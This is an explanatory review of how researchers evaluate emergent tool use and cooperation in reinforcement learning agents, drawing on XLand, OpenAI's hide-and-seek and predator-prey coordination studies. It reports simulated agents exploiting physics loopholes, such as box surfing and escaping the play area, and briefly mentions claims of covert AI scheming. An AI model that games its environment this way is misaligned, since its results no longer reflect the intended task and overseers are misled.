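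Relying on three training runs is still risky. *CRAX* (2026) trained every method in its benchmark 20 times on eight tasks and measured how quickly the uncertainty shrank as runs were added. The margin of error was about 90% of the average score with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, three runs gave a narrower interval than 20 did, because the first three happened to score similarly. On the hardest tasks, the margin was still about 30% after 20 runs, because an agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in the field, argues that nobody should trust bootstrap intervals from fewer than about 100 runs per algorithm and task.

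Smaller differences take more training runs to detect, and halving the difference requires about four times as many. In Reveron-Fonseca's grid world, detecting a 20-point gap in success rates between two kinds of agent took 3 pairs of runs, a 10-point gap took 11 and a 5-point gap took 43. For language models trained by reinforcement learning, *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that detecting a 5-point gap takes 16 runs per method and a 2-point gap takes about 100.

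Yes-or-no verdicts about whether an agent learned a task are far less reliable than success rates, yet people usually talk about tool use and cooperation in this yes-or-no form. Reveron-Fonseca's study counted the task as learned once an agent passed a threshold in two tests in a row. Replaying the same saved networks with different random draws changed the verdict for 8 of 30 runs, and detecting a 10-point difference in how often agents passed would have taken 93 pairs of runs.

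Large language models often cost too much to train repeatedly. *Two is better than one* (2026) relies on single runs that each took several days, and states that its error bars don't cover variation between runs. The size of that variation is hard to predict. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found that average scores for a model with 32 billion parameters varied by at most half a percentage point across three runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used a model with 35 billion parameters and found that the variation between runs was larger than the effect of any change it tested to the data or training recipe.

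Leaderboards can also rank agents by differences smaller than the uncertainty in their scores. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) audited a benchmark for agents that defend computer networks and reproduced two published scores, each with an interval about 20 points wide. The top two entries on the leaderboard are 4.65 points apart.

### Choosing what to show

If an agent makes a ramp once in a thousand episodes, someone who searches 3,000 episodes has a 95% chance of finding at least one. Stooke and colleagues recorded 30,000 episodes for their study of the network's internal activity, so a laboratory could easily search 3,000.

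Researchers can avoid cherry-picking by setting a rule for which episodes to show before they watch any. They could show the first ten, ten at random, or the best, worst and median, as long as they also publish the number of episodes and the success rate. A striking clip can still go at the top of the page if its caption gives the success rate.

Researchers can select training runs in the same way. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) mentions software with a built-in search for the best random seed, and Henderson and colleagues cite published work that reported only the top few runs. *Let's Play Again* (2019) treats this as a multiple comparisons problem, because with enough seeds, one will look good by chance. Picking the best moment of training has a similar effect. One newer algorithm had been scored by a maximum instead of its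 final result. When Agarwal and colleagues applied the same rule to an older algorithm, it scored far higher than the newer one. The practice continues in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, which bases its scores on the best policy at convergence over five runs.

Researchers studying ape language made much the same mistake. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes how they had so many hours of signing to choose from that they could easily find impressive combinations, such as "water bird" from the chimpanzee Washoe. The paper argues that current claims of AI scheming, in which a system covertly pursues its own aims, also rely on anecdotes.

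Even when researchers choose episodes honestly, they can still make up an explanation to fit them afterwards. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 11 papers that made 46 claims based on saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Forty of these claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with additional or more direct experimental evidence. Some could not be tested at all, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

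Atrey and colleagues then tested a famous explanation of how agents play Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Trained agents often dig a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it. The maps light up around the tunnel, which seems to confirm that the agent aims for it. If so, moving the tunnel sideways should move the bright patch too. They shifted and mirrored the bricks, and the pattern did not carry over to the new tunnel. This counts heavily against the map as evidence of aiming. Testing whether the agent does aim would require recording where the ball goes after such a shift.

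An explanation becomes testable once its author says which result would count against it, preferably before seeing the result. In Reveron-Fonseca's main experiment, for example, an agent with memory beat a smaller one without it by 25 points, and was ahead in 29 of 30 pairs of runs and tied in the other. The obvious explanation is that it remembered what it had seen, but memory could also have helped by letting it count steps, which was useful because the reward shrank with every step and the episode stopped after 32.

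Before running the follow-up, Reveron-Fonseca wrote down a prediction that the agent with memory should lead by at least 15 points over a network of the same size that had no memory but was given the time as an input. On fresh maps it led by 3.3 points, with a 95% interval of 0.9 to 6.0. The original advantage was real and highly repeatable, but most of it came from knowing the time. Without the written threshold, the smaller lead could easily have been mistaken for confirmation, because it was statistically significant and in the expected direction.

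Researchers who fix their predictions in advance can still add comparisons later. Reveron-Fonseca added one of the most informative comparisons in that study, a memory-free network of the same size that wasn't told the time, after seeing part of the results. It scored 65.1%, against 91.7% for the version that was told the time. Reveron-Fonseca labelled the comparison exploratory so that readers know to give it less weight. Atif and colleagues also committed to their predictions in advance, and several of those predictions failed. For the ramp, a reasonable prediction would be that trained agents beat matched random throwers by at least 15 points in at least eight of ten training runs.

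### When rare behaviour matters

A defender of the XLand films could reasonably reply that this counting misses the point, because something can be rare and still important. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that early landmarks such as the backgammon program TD-Gammon demonstrated what was possible and did not attempt strong scientific claims. One authentic recording is enough to show that something is possible, preferably with the saved network and starting state so that others can replay it.

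Rare successes also matter because further training can reinforce only behaviour that sometimes succeeds, as the title of *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) states. Its experiments include 210 training runs, with successes as rare as one in 10,000. Some training methods compare a group of attempts at the same problem and reinforce the better ones. If a behaviour succeeds once in 100 attempts, a group of 64 has about a 47% chance of including at least one success. At one success in 10,000, the chance is 0.6%. To show that a rare ramp is the beginning of a skill, researchers would need to continue training from that agent several times and check whether ramps become common sooner than when training continues from a similar agent that never made one.

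Showing that training caused the rare behaviour requires a baseline and many episodes. If a matched random agent never makes a ramp in 1,000 episodes, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, so two successes in 1,000 by a trained agent would not show that training made a difference. Twenty successes in 10,000 episodes, compared with none in 10,000 for the random agent, would be strong evidence that it did, at least for that one network.

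The comparison with chance matters much less if the behaviour is harmful. An agent that takes a harmful action once in 10,000 episodes will take it about 100 times in a million, and the damage is the same whether the agent was skilled or lucky. Judging the risk requires a good estimate of the rate under the conditions in which people will use the agent, and a single video can't provide one.

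## New tasks and altered training conditions

Counting episodes can rule out luck only under the conditions in which the agent played them. Researchers can test how widely a behaviour works by giving the trained agent tasks it never met in training, and they can investigate where the behaviour comes from by changing the training and checking whether it still appears. They have done both with XLand and with an earlier OpenAI project in which agents played hide-and-seek.

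### XLand's held-out tasks

Stooke and colleagues tested their agents on 1,678 combinations of a world and a game, each with seven different co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks. None of these worlds or games appeared in training. However, similar programs generated the training and test tasks, using the same objects, physics and predicates, so the test mostly measures how well an agent handles new combinations of familiar parts.

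The final agent earned some reward in 95% of the test tasks, which is an easy standard to meet because one rewarded time step out of 900 is enough. All but one of the remaining tasks required the agent to make another player hold an object or stand on a particular floor. In the other, a physics bug had put the target out of reach. Stooke and colleagues judged all of these remaining tasks impossible even for a human, so they report that the agent scores in every test task that people can solve. They judged this after seeing which tasks the agent had failed, but the judgement is reasonable, since a player can't force an opponent to pick something up.

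Maximum scores vary widely between games in XLand, so Stooke and colleagues divided the agent's score in each game by the score that the best mixture of their trained agents could secure. On this scale, the final agent's median was 112%, and it reached at least 82% in 90% of games. Scores can exceed 100% because they are measured against other agents' performance rather than perfect play.

The result for solvable tasks doesn't extend to the 42 tasks that the researchers wrote by hand, some of which the agent failed completely. In one kind, the agent has to build a ramp to reach a target across a chasm, but it falls in and can't get out. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agents assume they cannot get trapped. A simpler explanation is that they never learned to stop at the edge, since no training world contained an inescapable pit and agents lost at most some time by dropping off a ledge.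 The agent also failed tasks that required building several ramps to climb several floors.

In another failed task, the agent has to get a second player onto a particular floor, and that player's only goal is to stay near the agent. Walking to the floor would probably be enough, but the agent can't see the other player's goal, so it would have to try things and watch how the other player reacts. It doesn't do this, so whatever led it to shuffle the three cubes did not lead it to experiment with other players.

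### More training, a new goal and missing ingredients

Stooke and colleagues also fine-tuned the agent, training it further on a selection of the hand-written tasks for 100 million steps each, or about 30 minutes. They measured scores as a percentage of 900, an upper bound that assumes one point for every time step. The agent averaged 39% before fine-tuning and 77% afterwards. A new network trained for the same number of steps averaged 9% and scored nothing on most of the tasks. As percentages of the best possible score, these averages must be somewhat higher, because even a perfect player needs time to reach the objects.

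The agent had already taken 200 billion steps in its final generation alone, 2,000 times as many as the new network got. The comparison therefore shows that the earlier training helped, but not why. The agent may have learned problem-solving strategies, or it may have learned to see, steer and pick things up, which a new network has to learn before it can do anything else. Testing a third agent trained only to walk around and carry objects would help to distinguish these explanations. In the task with the follower, fine-tuning did teach the agent to lead the other player to the right floor consistently. The same network could support this behaviour, even though the original training had not produced it.

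In a separate test, Stooke and colleagues changed the agent's goal in the middle of an episode, which never happened in training. They used 500 tasks with a single predicate as the goal and co-players that did nothing. The agent pursued one goal for 450 steps and then received another for the remaining 900. It scored almost exactly as well on the new goal as an agent whose memory they had wiped at the moment of the switch.

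The agent therefore doesn't get stuck on its first goal, but this is less surprising given how the network is designed. The part that stores past observations never receives the goal, which enters at a later stage, so an old goal can distort little in memory. The agent with its memory intact had already spent 450 steps in the same world and could have learned where things were, but any such knowledge did not noticeably improve its score.

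In ablations, which repeat the training with one ingredient removed, the program that kept choosing tasks at the right difficulty mattered most. In a setup similar to the third generation, removing it lowered the score at the 10th percentile by about 65%. Removing the system that replaced weak agents with altered copies of strong ones lowered it by only about 20%. In the first generation, agents with both the task-choosing program and self reward-play earned some reward in 84% of tasks after 16 billion steps, while agents without any of these aids learned nothing useful.

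All of these ablations measured only scores, so they don't show whether an agent trained without self reward-play would still throw objects around when stuck. We would need to know that to trace the behaviour in the films to its source. OpenAI's project came closer to finding the source of its agents' behaviour, because the researchers also recorded which strategies appeared.

### Six strategies in hide-and-seek

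In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with random walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. At every step, each hider received +1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. For the first 40% of each episode, the seekers could not move and no agent received a reward, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents received no reward for touching objects.

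The agents trained by self-play, and their strategies changed in a regular order. At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began to build forts by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them. After about 75 million more, the seekers learned to drag a ramp to the fort and jump in. After only another 10 million, the hiders learned to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building the fort.

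Baker and colleagues expected the sequence to end there. But after a total of 380 million episodes, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, use the ramp to climb onto the box, and ride the box to the fort. The hiders eventually responded by locking every box they weren't using. All this is emergent behaviour by the definition used here, since the reward depends only on who can see whom. It is also much better documented than the XLand ramp, because Baker and colleagues tracked how far the boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked, and they plotted three separate training runs.

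The evidence for teamwork is weaker. When defending against box-riding, teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. Baker and colleagues interpret this as division of labour, but two hiders who ignored each other would probably also lock more boxes than one.

The riding, which Baker and colleagues call box surfing, exploits a quirk of the simulation. An agent can push itself along whether or not it is touching the ground, so if it grabs the box under its feet, both move. The agents found other loopholes too. Some hiders escaped from the play area behind a shield of boxes, and some agents exploited inaccuracies in the physics. Box surfing is plainly a by-product of the movement rules, and changing one line of them might eliminate it. But it worked well enough in the simulation to force the hiders to change their strategy.

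### What the strategies depended on

Baker and colleagues then made the training environment less varied and counted how many of the six stages still appeared.

| Players per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | random | none | 4 |
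| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | fixed | none | 2 |

"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" concludes that randomness helps the strategies emerge. The counts are consistent with this, but the walls make most of the difference. As long as there were random walls, fixing the team size and the boxes changed nothing. Removing the walls takes away more than variety, because a hider who uses a wall as the back of a fort needs fewer boxes. In a simpler version of the game, the inner walls stayed in the same place and only the doors moved, and the agents still went through the first four stages, so perhaps having walls mattered more than varying them.

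Training settings unrelated to the game also mattered. The standard training run processed 64,000 short chunks of experience at a time, and runs that processed 16,000 or fewer never converged. During training, a separate network that estimated future reward received information about the whole environment. When Baker and colleagues restricted it to what the agents could observe, the agents never got past ramp use with the same computing power. A behaviour that fails to appear after a change in training may only need more training, so a laboratory with a smaller budget might have concluded that hide-and-seek doesn't lead to ramp defence at all.

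To test whether competition was necessary, the researchers replaced it with a reward for reaching situations that the agent had seldom visited. When this reward counted only the positions of boxes, a lone agent moved boxes a great deal. When it counted everything the agents could observe, they moved boxes much less. The curiosity reward therefore produced much interaction with objects only when the designers had chosen to count box positions, a choice they didn't have to make when agents competed.

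Changing the game's rules sometimes produced a different strategy from the one the designers intended. In one version, the hiders had to protect 50 pieces of food, and Baker and colleagues hoped they would build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and walled them in with boxes. In another version, food appeared at changing places in the middle of the arena, and the hiders could eat it only while hidden. They learned to build a fort around the whole feeding area when its sides were a fifth of the arena's length, but when the sides were a quarter of that length, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

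### Five transfer tests

The trained hiders coped fairly well with small changes to the game. Their reward fell only gradually with four to six hiders, or with three or four ramps, although training had never included more than three hiders or two ramps. To test whether the agents had also learned something they could use outside the game, Baker and colleagues designed five single-agent tasks with the same physics, actions and kinds of object. They compared agents trained on hide-and-seek with agents trained on the curiosity reward and with newly initialized networks.

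Object Counting tests whether the agent keeps track of things it can no longer see. Six boxes move behind walls to the left or right, and a small classifier added to the frozen network has to predict how many went each way. The hide-and-seek network did slightly worse on this task than the one trained on curiosity.

The agents continued to train on the other four tasks. In Lock and Return, the agent has to find a box among six rooms, lock it and return to where it started. In Sequential Lock, it has to discover the right order in which to lock four boxes, using ramps to get between rooms. In Construction from Blueprint, it has to put boxes on up to four marked sites. The hide-and-seek agents learned these three tasks faster than both other groups and reached slightly higher scores. In the fourth task, Shelter Construction, the agent has to enclose a cylinder with boxes. The hide-and-seek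 agents took slightly longer than new networks to reach about the same score on this task.

This last result is striking because enclosing something with boxes is the closest of the five tasks to building a fort. In tests of agents saved at each stage of the game, those from the running-and-chasing stage, which had not yet learned to use any tools, did about as well on the two construction tasks as agents from later stages. Hundreds of millions of episodes that included building forts gave no clear advantage on these tasks. Memory did seem to improve, with agents from the sixth stage scoring 20% higher on Lock and Return than agents from the first. On Object Counting, agents from the first stage beat every other group but lost that advantage with further training.

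Baker and colleagues believe that the agents' skills were too entangled with the rest of what they had learned to be easy to reuse. They suspect that the successful transfers reused the network's way of representing the scene, not skills such as building. The tests may also underestimate the agents. Baker and colleagues replaced the final layer of each network, so an agent had to relearn how to turn its internal activity into actions. They also set the inputs for other players to zero, and a network that had always built forts to keep seekers out may not treat a cylinder in an empty room as something to enclose.

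### Does an agent generalise only along what varied?

Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher giving a personal view, used the two projects to support a general argument about training. Suppose every training task sends the agent to a yellow pyramid. The rules "go to the yellow pyramid" and "go to the pyramid named in the goal" then earn the same reward, and the network may learn only the narrower one. If the colour varies, the narrower rule fails during training and the network has to learn the wider one. According to Shah, an agent will cope with new values of a feature if and only if that feature varied in training. He adds that this is the main effect, not literally true in every case.

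XLand's agents trained on an enormous variety of goals and worlds, and they handled new goals and adapted quickly with fine-tuning. The hide-and-seek agents trained on a single goal in less varied worlds, had fewer than ten strategies to learn to beat, and transferred poorly. This fits the argument, but the projects also differed in their networks, amount of training and tests. XLand's agents kept their whole network and received each new goal in a familiar format, while the hide-and-seek agents lost their final layer and got no description of the task.

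Shah predicted that the agents would fail at goals that XLand's goal language can't express, such as "move all the pyramids near each other", and that they would also fail in any environment that did not closely resemble XLand.

The first prediction is narrower than it looks. A standard XLand test world contains exactly three pyramids, one of each colour, so a designer could express the same goal as three "near" predicates joined by "and", a format the agent knows. The agent would still be unable to read the word "all" or apply it to any number of pyramids. Daniel Kokotajlo suggested a bet that agents with ten times the network size and ten times the training would do decently if XLand's goals supported this kind of logic. His bet is compatible with Shah's argument, because the new training would supply the missing variation.

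On these grounds, Shah concluded that the agents had learned general strategies for one class of games rather than "general strategies for problem solving". He still found the work impressive and thought the same methods could produce useful agents in broader settings.

The early reader who had defended the agents' habit of moving things around until something works was more optimistic. This reader thought XLand had given the agents a set of strategies they could apply flexibly, and expected fine-tuning to work well in other physical environments too, because adapting a strategy should be easier than learning one from scratch.

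The disagreement is about whether the agent has learned to "rearrange things when stuck" in a form it can use in a different environment. XLand's fine-tuning results can't settle this, because the agent was fine-tuned only on tasks within XLand. Hide-and-seek offers some evidence against reusable skills, since agents that had learned to build forts had no advantage at building shelters, even in the same physics. A better test would fine-tune an XLand agent in another 3D environment and compare it with an agent that had learned only to move and carry things.

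XLand's hand-written tasks provide evidence for both sides. The chasm fits Shah's argument, because training never varied whether a pit had a way out. The ramp episode is harder to reconcile with it, because the agent reached the upper floor even though training never varied whether a world had a route there. Shah could reply that slabs, slopes and thrown objects had all varied in training, so every part of the solution was familiar. But the argument has a weakness, because unless someone lists the relevant features in advance, any success can be called familiar and any failure new.

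### Later open-ended agents

DeepMind's later XLand project, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, allows a more controlled check. Its agent, AdA (Adaptive Agent), plays in worlds with hidden rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might disappear and a purple cube appear. Unlike the 2021 agent, AdA receives its previous reward as an input, so it gets a direct signal when something has worked. It improved with repeated trials on over 80% of held-out tasks.

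The researchers trained agents on a pool of either 200 million or 25 billion tasks, keeping everything else the same. As Shah's argument predicts, the larger pool produced higher scores on held-out tasks, and the benefit was greater for the larger of two networks. Like the project's other ablations, this one used a single training run per condition, which the researchers justify by the low variation they saw between runs.

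AdA's failures are also consistent with its abilities depending on its training. Humans could solve a task called Spacer Tool, in which a player has to use one object to move another, but AdA couldn't. The researchers note that this situation is extremely rare in XLand. The number of trials over which AdA kept improving also depended on its training, though only loosely. After training on episodes of one to six trials, it improved for up to 13 trials but no further. When the researchers raised the maximum in training to 24 trials and extended the agent's memory, it could adapt over episodes of more than 30 minutes.

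AdA also gives some support to the toolbox view. It tries combinations of objects, notices which one works and repeats it more efficiently. This is a general strategy by most standards, and AdA applies it to rules it has never encountered. It could learn the strategy because the rules changed from task to task, so no fixed solution would work. The variation in training seems to determine how general a strategy becomes, and the AdA results don't show such a strategy working outside XLand.

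*Emergence of Collective Open-Ended Exploration from Decentralized Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Bornemann, Nisioti and colleagues, 2023) studied two agents with separate networks in a 2D world. In every episode, the agents had to complete a chain of three subtasks, such as combining two objects or carrying one to a machine, without being told what the subtasks were. When the researchers replaced all the movable objects with new shapes and colours, performance did not drop. During training, an object's appearance had never indicated its function, so the agents had no reason to rely on appearance.

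The agents also handled chains of six subtasks, with four times as many steps to complete them. They did better when the researchers set all rewards to zero during this test. Bornemann and colleagues suggest that the agents had developed an intrinsic motivation to explore. But the agents received their previous reward as an input, and the rewards for later subtasks were larger than any in training. Setting the rewards to zero may have helped by removing these unfamiliar inputs.

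Researchers have continued to build open-ended settings, and *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) provides a benchmark for those with several agents. Pantè and colleagues expect an agent in such a setting to adapt to any situation "in the given domain", which is close to the limit Shah described.

Emergent behaviour can also arise without varied tasks. Bastankhah and colleagues found exploration in agents with a single goal and traced it to a training objective. Varied tasks may be necessary for a behaviour to carry over to new conditions, even if they aren't necessary for it to appear.

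Bornemann and colleagues also tested the agents on a task that required cooperation, though a single agent could complete every training task alone. One agent had to keep a pressure plate active while the other carried an object to a machine, and the pair succeeded in 45% of trials. Videos show that both agents often got stuck in a loop, stepping away from the plate and rushing back when it switched off, until one wandered off to explore and found the object.

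Bornemann and colleagues attribute this to a habit of splitting up learned in training, and they acknowledge that it is difficult to isolate which behaviours make the cooperation possible. They give no baseline for the plate task, so the 45% could reflect two agents responding to each other, or one agent drawn to the plate while the other explores as it would alone. Replacing the agent at the plate with a simple program that holds the plate down would show how much of the success depends on that agent's learned behaviour.

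## Measuring teamwork: does the team do better than its members?

A success rate like the 45% in the pressure-plate test can't show how much of the result comes from teamwork. To find out, researchers have to compare the team with its members. They have tried games that offer a choice between cooperating and competing, measures of how closely agents' moves depend on each other, and tests that swap one partner for another. Several of these methods measure something other than teamwork.

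### Two games for XLand's agents

The counts behind DeepMind's claim that XLand's agents learn to cooperate come from two small games. Stooke and colleagues saved 13 checkpoints of the final generation, one every 10 billion training steps, and paired each with every checkpoint, including a copy of itself. They ran 1,000 episodes for each of the 169 (13 × 13) pairings. The agents had trained only with co-players from earlier generations, so they had not learned to play these games against each other.

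In the conflict-avoidance game, one player scores by putting either a purple or a yellow sphere on the orange floor, while the other needs the yellow sphere on the grey floor. Both spheres are equally far away, so the first player's only obvious reason to choose the purple one is to stay out of the other's way. Later training checkpoints avoided the conflict more often when playing with copies of themselves, but their scores did not clearly improve.

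However, the player with a choice never sees the other's goal, so it would have to work out from the other's movements which sphere to avoid. A preference for purple that grew during training would produce the same curve, as would a habit of going to one side. The paper's main text mentions 1,000 worlds, but according to the appendix this game ran in a single world, so the purple sphere always started in the same place. An easy check would be to replace the other player with one that stands still. An agent that was avoiding conflict should then lose its preference for the purple sphere.

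Stooke and colleagues also report that early checkpoints, which did not avoid conflict, earned less the better trained their opponents were. The conflict could explain this, but a better-trained opponent also reaches the yellow sphere sooner, which would lower the early checkpoint's score in any fight over it.

The other game is a version of Chicken in which each player can cooperate or try to dominate. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one tries to dominate, that player gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both try, neither gets anything. As training went on, agents cooperated more with copies of themselves. They dominated the earliest checkpoints more than they dominated equals. Stooke and colleagues suggest that cooperation takes two capable players, so it is harder with a weak partner and becomes the preferred solution between equals.

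The exact goals could explain both trends without any preference on the agents' part. The cooperative option requires, among other things, that the *opponent* can see a yellow pyramid. The dominating options require that the player can see the pyramid and the opponent can't, so neither player can dominate once both have found it. Two well-trained copies will usually both find it, while a barely trained opponent often won't. If Stooke and colleagues classified episodes by which option came true, both trends could appear even if no agent ever chose between cooperating and dominating.

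Shared habits are another possible explanation, since two copies may look for the same things in the same order. Adjacent checkpoints are about equally strong but also nearly the same network, so the 169 pairings can't separate the effect of equal skill from that of similarity. Pairing the agent with an equally strong one from a separate training run would help separate the two.

The payoffs are also a problem. An XLand player earns no more for meeting two options at once than for meeting one, so the 2 in the payoff table stands for two ways to score, not two points. Even taken at face value, the payoffs don't make the game much of a dilemma. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) lists the inequalities that define a social dilemma, in which self-interest works against the common good. Two of them require a player to prefer mutual cooperation both to being exploited and to an even chance of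 exploiting the other or being exploited. XLand's Chicken meets neither, because a player gets 1 from mutual cooperation, 1 from being exploited and an average of 1.5 from the even chance. The pair earns 3 in total when one player exploits the other and only 2 when both cooperate, so the rise in cooperation would have made the team worse off.

### Payoffs measured from play

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) avoided this problem by measuring the payoffs instead of assuming them. A sequential social dilemma plays out over many steps, so cooperativeness becomes "a property that applies to policies, not elementary actions", as quoted in *Escaping the State of Nature*. Leibo and colleagues took policies that had turned out cooperative or selfish, matched them against each other, and used the average returns to fill in two-by-two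 payoff tables. Some of the tables were prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player gains by being selfish whatever the other does, although both would be better off cooperating.

In the game Gathering, two players collect apples, and each can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from play. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey and earn more if both are close by at the capture. Agents in Gathering fired more often when apples were scarce. Peaceful play therefore depends partly on the supply of apples, and anyone who claims that agents are cooperative has to state how much there was to compete for. XLand's conflict-avoidance game had a spare sphere, so a player who gave way lost very little.

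Leibo and colleagues also found that whether cooperation takes more coordination than selfishness depends on the game. It does in Wolfpack, where hunting alone is easier to learn, but in Gathering the selfish policy takes more coordination because the agent has to aim at a moving rival. Counting cooperative choices, as in the XLand games, therefore doesn't measure how well agents act together.

### The pair's extra gain

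A more direct approach is to measure what each agent achieves without its usual partner. Atif and Atif did this for pairs of predators by replacing one member of the pair with a predator that moves at random. Let C(A, B) be the number of captures per step when trained predators A and B hunt together, and let R stand for a random predator. The pair's extra gain is

[C(A, B) − C(R, R)] − [C(A, R) − C(R, R)] − [C(R, B) − C(R, R)]

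The first bracket is the trained pair's advantage over two random predators. The formula subtracts the other two brackets, which are the advantages that A and B each bring on their own.

Suppose that two random hunters make 0.02 captures per step, each trained hunter makes 0.05 with a random partner, and the trained pair makes 0.08. The trained pair's advantage over the random pair is 0.06. Each trained hunter's own advantage is 0.03, and these add up to 0.06, so the extra gain is zero. The trained pair catches prey four times as fast as the random pair, but we would expect the same improvement from two good hunters who ignore each other. If the trained pair made 0.10 captures per step, the extra gain would be 0.02. If it made 0.06, the extra gain would be −0.02, which would suggest that the hunters get in each other's way.

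A positive extra gain doesn't always mean a better team. If the trained pair still made 0.08 captures per step but each member managed only 0.03 with a random partner, the extra gain would be 0.06 − 0.01 − 0.01 = 0.04. The team would be as good as before, and the extra gain would have risen only because its members had become worse at hunting without each other.

The extra gain also depends on the task. In the box-pushing task, an agent with a random partner will rarely deliver the large box, so nearly any pair that delivers it will have a large extra gain, even if both agents have learned only to walk to the box and push. The measure is more informative when one agent could do the job alone.

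### Predators that gang up without coordinating

In the study by Atif and Atif, two predators chase two prey on a grid of five by five or eight by eight cells with a few obstacles. All four agents move at the same time, and a predator can capture a prey alone by ending up in the same cell. The episode ends after two captures or 200 steps. Atif and Atif tested six settings, combining three speed conditions (equal, faster predators or faster prey) with two stamina conditions (unlimited, or a small reserve that moving uses up and resting restores).

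They also compared two ways of learning. Under independent Q-learning, each agent has its own table of values and learns from its own reward. Under central Q-learning, a team shares one table that covers all 25 combinations of its two members' actions, and it learns from their summed reward. The predators and the prey could each use either method, which gave four pairings. With six settings, that made 24 combinations on each grid, and they ran training ten times for each.

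After training, Atif and Atif switched learning off, ran each team for 500 episodes, and took seven measures. Four concern positions: how often the two predators are nearest to different prey, how often both are within a step of a captured prey, how often they stand on opposite sides of a prey when both are near it, and how far apart the prey stay. The fifth is how much one predator's move reveals about the other's in the same situation. The sixth is the extra gain, and the seventh is the time a predator loses when it gets an unfamiliar partner.

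A team counted as coordinated only if it had a positive extra gain and also caught prey together, or flanked them, more often than random predators did against the same trained prey. Using the same prey matters because badly trained prey could make any predators look organised.

On the small grid, trained predators caught prey together more often than random ones in 20 of the 24 combinations, by up to 42 percentage points. However, they flanked less in 21 combinations, because they mostly approached the prey from the same side, and the pair did better than its members in only two. Anyone watching would probably have called this pack hunting, but Atif and Atif point out that two predators that each chase the nearest prey would behave the same way. Holding back to cut off the prey's escape might help the team, but it is worse for the predator that waits, much as in Wolfpack.

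Both exceptions involved independently trained predators hunting centrally trained prey with unlimited stamina. The extra gain was 0.009 captures per step with faster predators and 0.023 with faster prey. Atif and Atif call these cases fragile, partly because they only just reached statistical significance, at p = 0.047. But that was the lowest p-value possible, since the minimum with ten runs is about 0.002, which rises to 0.047 after correcting for 24 comparisons. The better reason is that both gains disappeared when the agents always took their best move, instead of moving at random 10% of the time as they had in training.

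Such a strict test can also miss weaker teamwork. An effect present in seven of ten runs would fail it, so the result on the small grid is best read as a lack of strong, consistent coordination.

Atif and Atif wrote down twelve predictions before computing any of these measures on trained agents. They report outcomes for eleven, all for the small grid. The twelfth concerned the larger grid at an earlier training budget.

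| Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Trained predators coordinate little, whatever their method | narrowly refuted |
| They coordinate more when slower than the prey | refuted |
| They coordinate more with limited stamina | refuted |
| Central learners coordinate more than independent ones, yet capture more slowly | only the slower capture held |
| Central learners coordinate no more than independent ones | not supported |
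| Central learners that act on the best joint action score higher on coordination when prey are faster | supported |
| Speed and stamina affect coordination differently under the two methods | supported |
| The prey's method changes how much the predators coordinate | supported |
| Independent learners depend more on their usual partner | not supported |
| Faster prey keep further apart | refuted |
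| The methods swap places in performance without a change in coordination | refuted |

The main prediction failed only because of the two fragile exceptions, and it held when agents took only their best moves. Centrally trained predators caught prey together less often than independent ones in all 12 comparisons, so the prediction that central learning helps coordination and the prediction that it makes no difference both failed. The centrally trained predators also never met the full definition of coordination.

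Predators caught prey together most often when predators and prey were equally fast and least often when the prey were faster, the opposite of what Atif and Atif had expected from earlier work on collaborative hunting. But the larger of the two extra gains appeared with faster prey. A study that measured only whether predators were in the same place, and not whether they helped each other, would have drawn the wrong conclusion about when they make good partners.

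The strongest teamwork came from a variant of central learning. Normally each centrally trained predator picked its move by averaging over everything its partner might do. In the variant, both predators took the best joint action in the shared table. With faster prey and unlimited stamina, this cut the average capture time from 40.8 steps to 23.7, with an improvement in all ten runs, and the pair did better than its individual members. Atif and Atif still did not call these predators "coordinated", because they caught prey together no more often than random ones. That seems too strict, since two hunters could help each other by spreading out. A better reason for caution is that both moves came from one table, which is closer to a single player moving two pieces than to two agents who have learned to work together.

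On the larger grid, none of the 24 combinations showed coordination, and the variant's advantage disappeared too. The agents had visited only about half of the possible situations there, most of them once or twice. The tie-breaking default that made predators' moves look linked on this grid did not raise the extra gain, because drifting the same way by default doesn't make two predators better at hunting. It did affect the score, since episodes between teams that used it ended 6.5 to 18 steps sooner, mostly because of how it made the prey move. Someone looking only at capture times and linked moves could therefore have mistaken two effects of the same default for teamwork.

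The agents in these results learned with small tables of values rather than neural networks, which can apply what they learn in one situation to similar ones. Their task also never requires teamwork. Atif and Atif built a version in which a capture requires two predators but did not run it, so we don't know whether the same agents would coordinate if they had to.

### Linked moves without any contact

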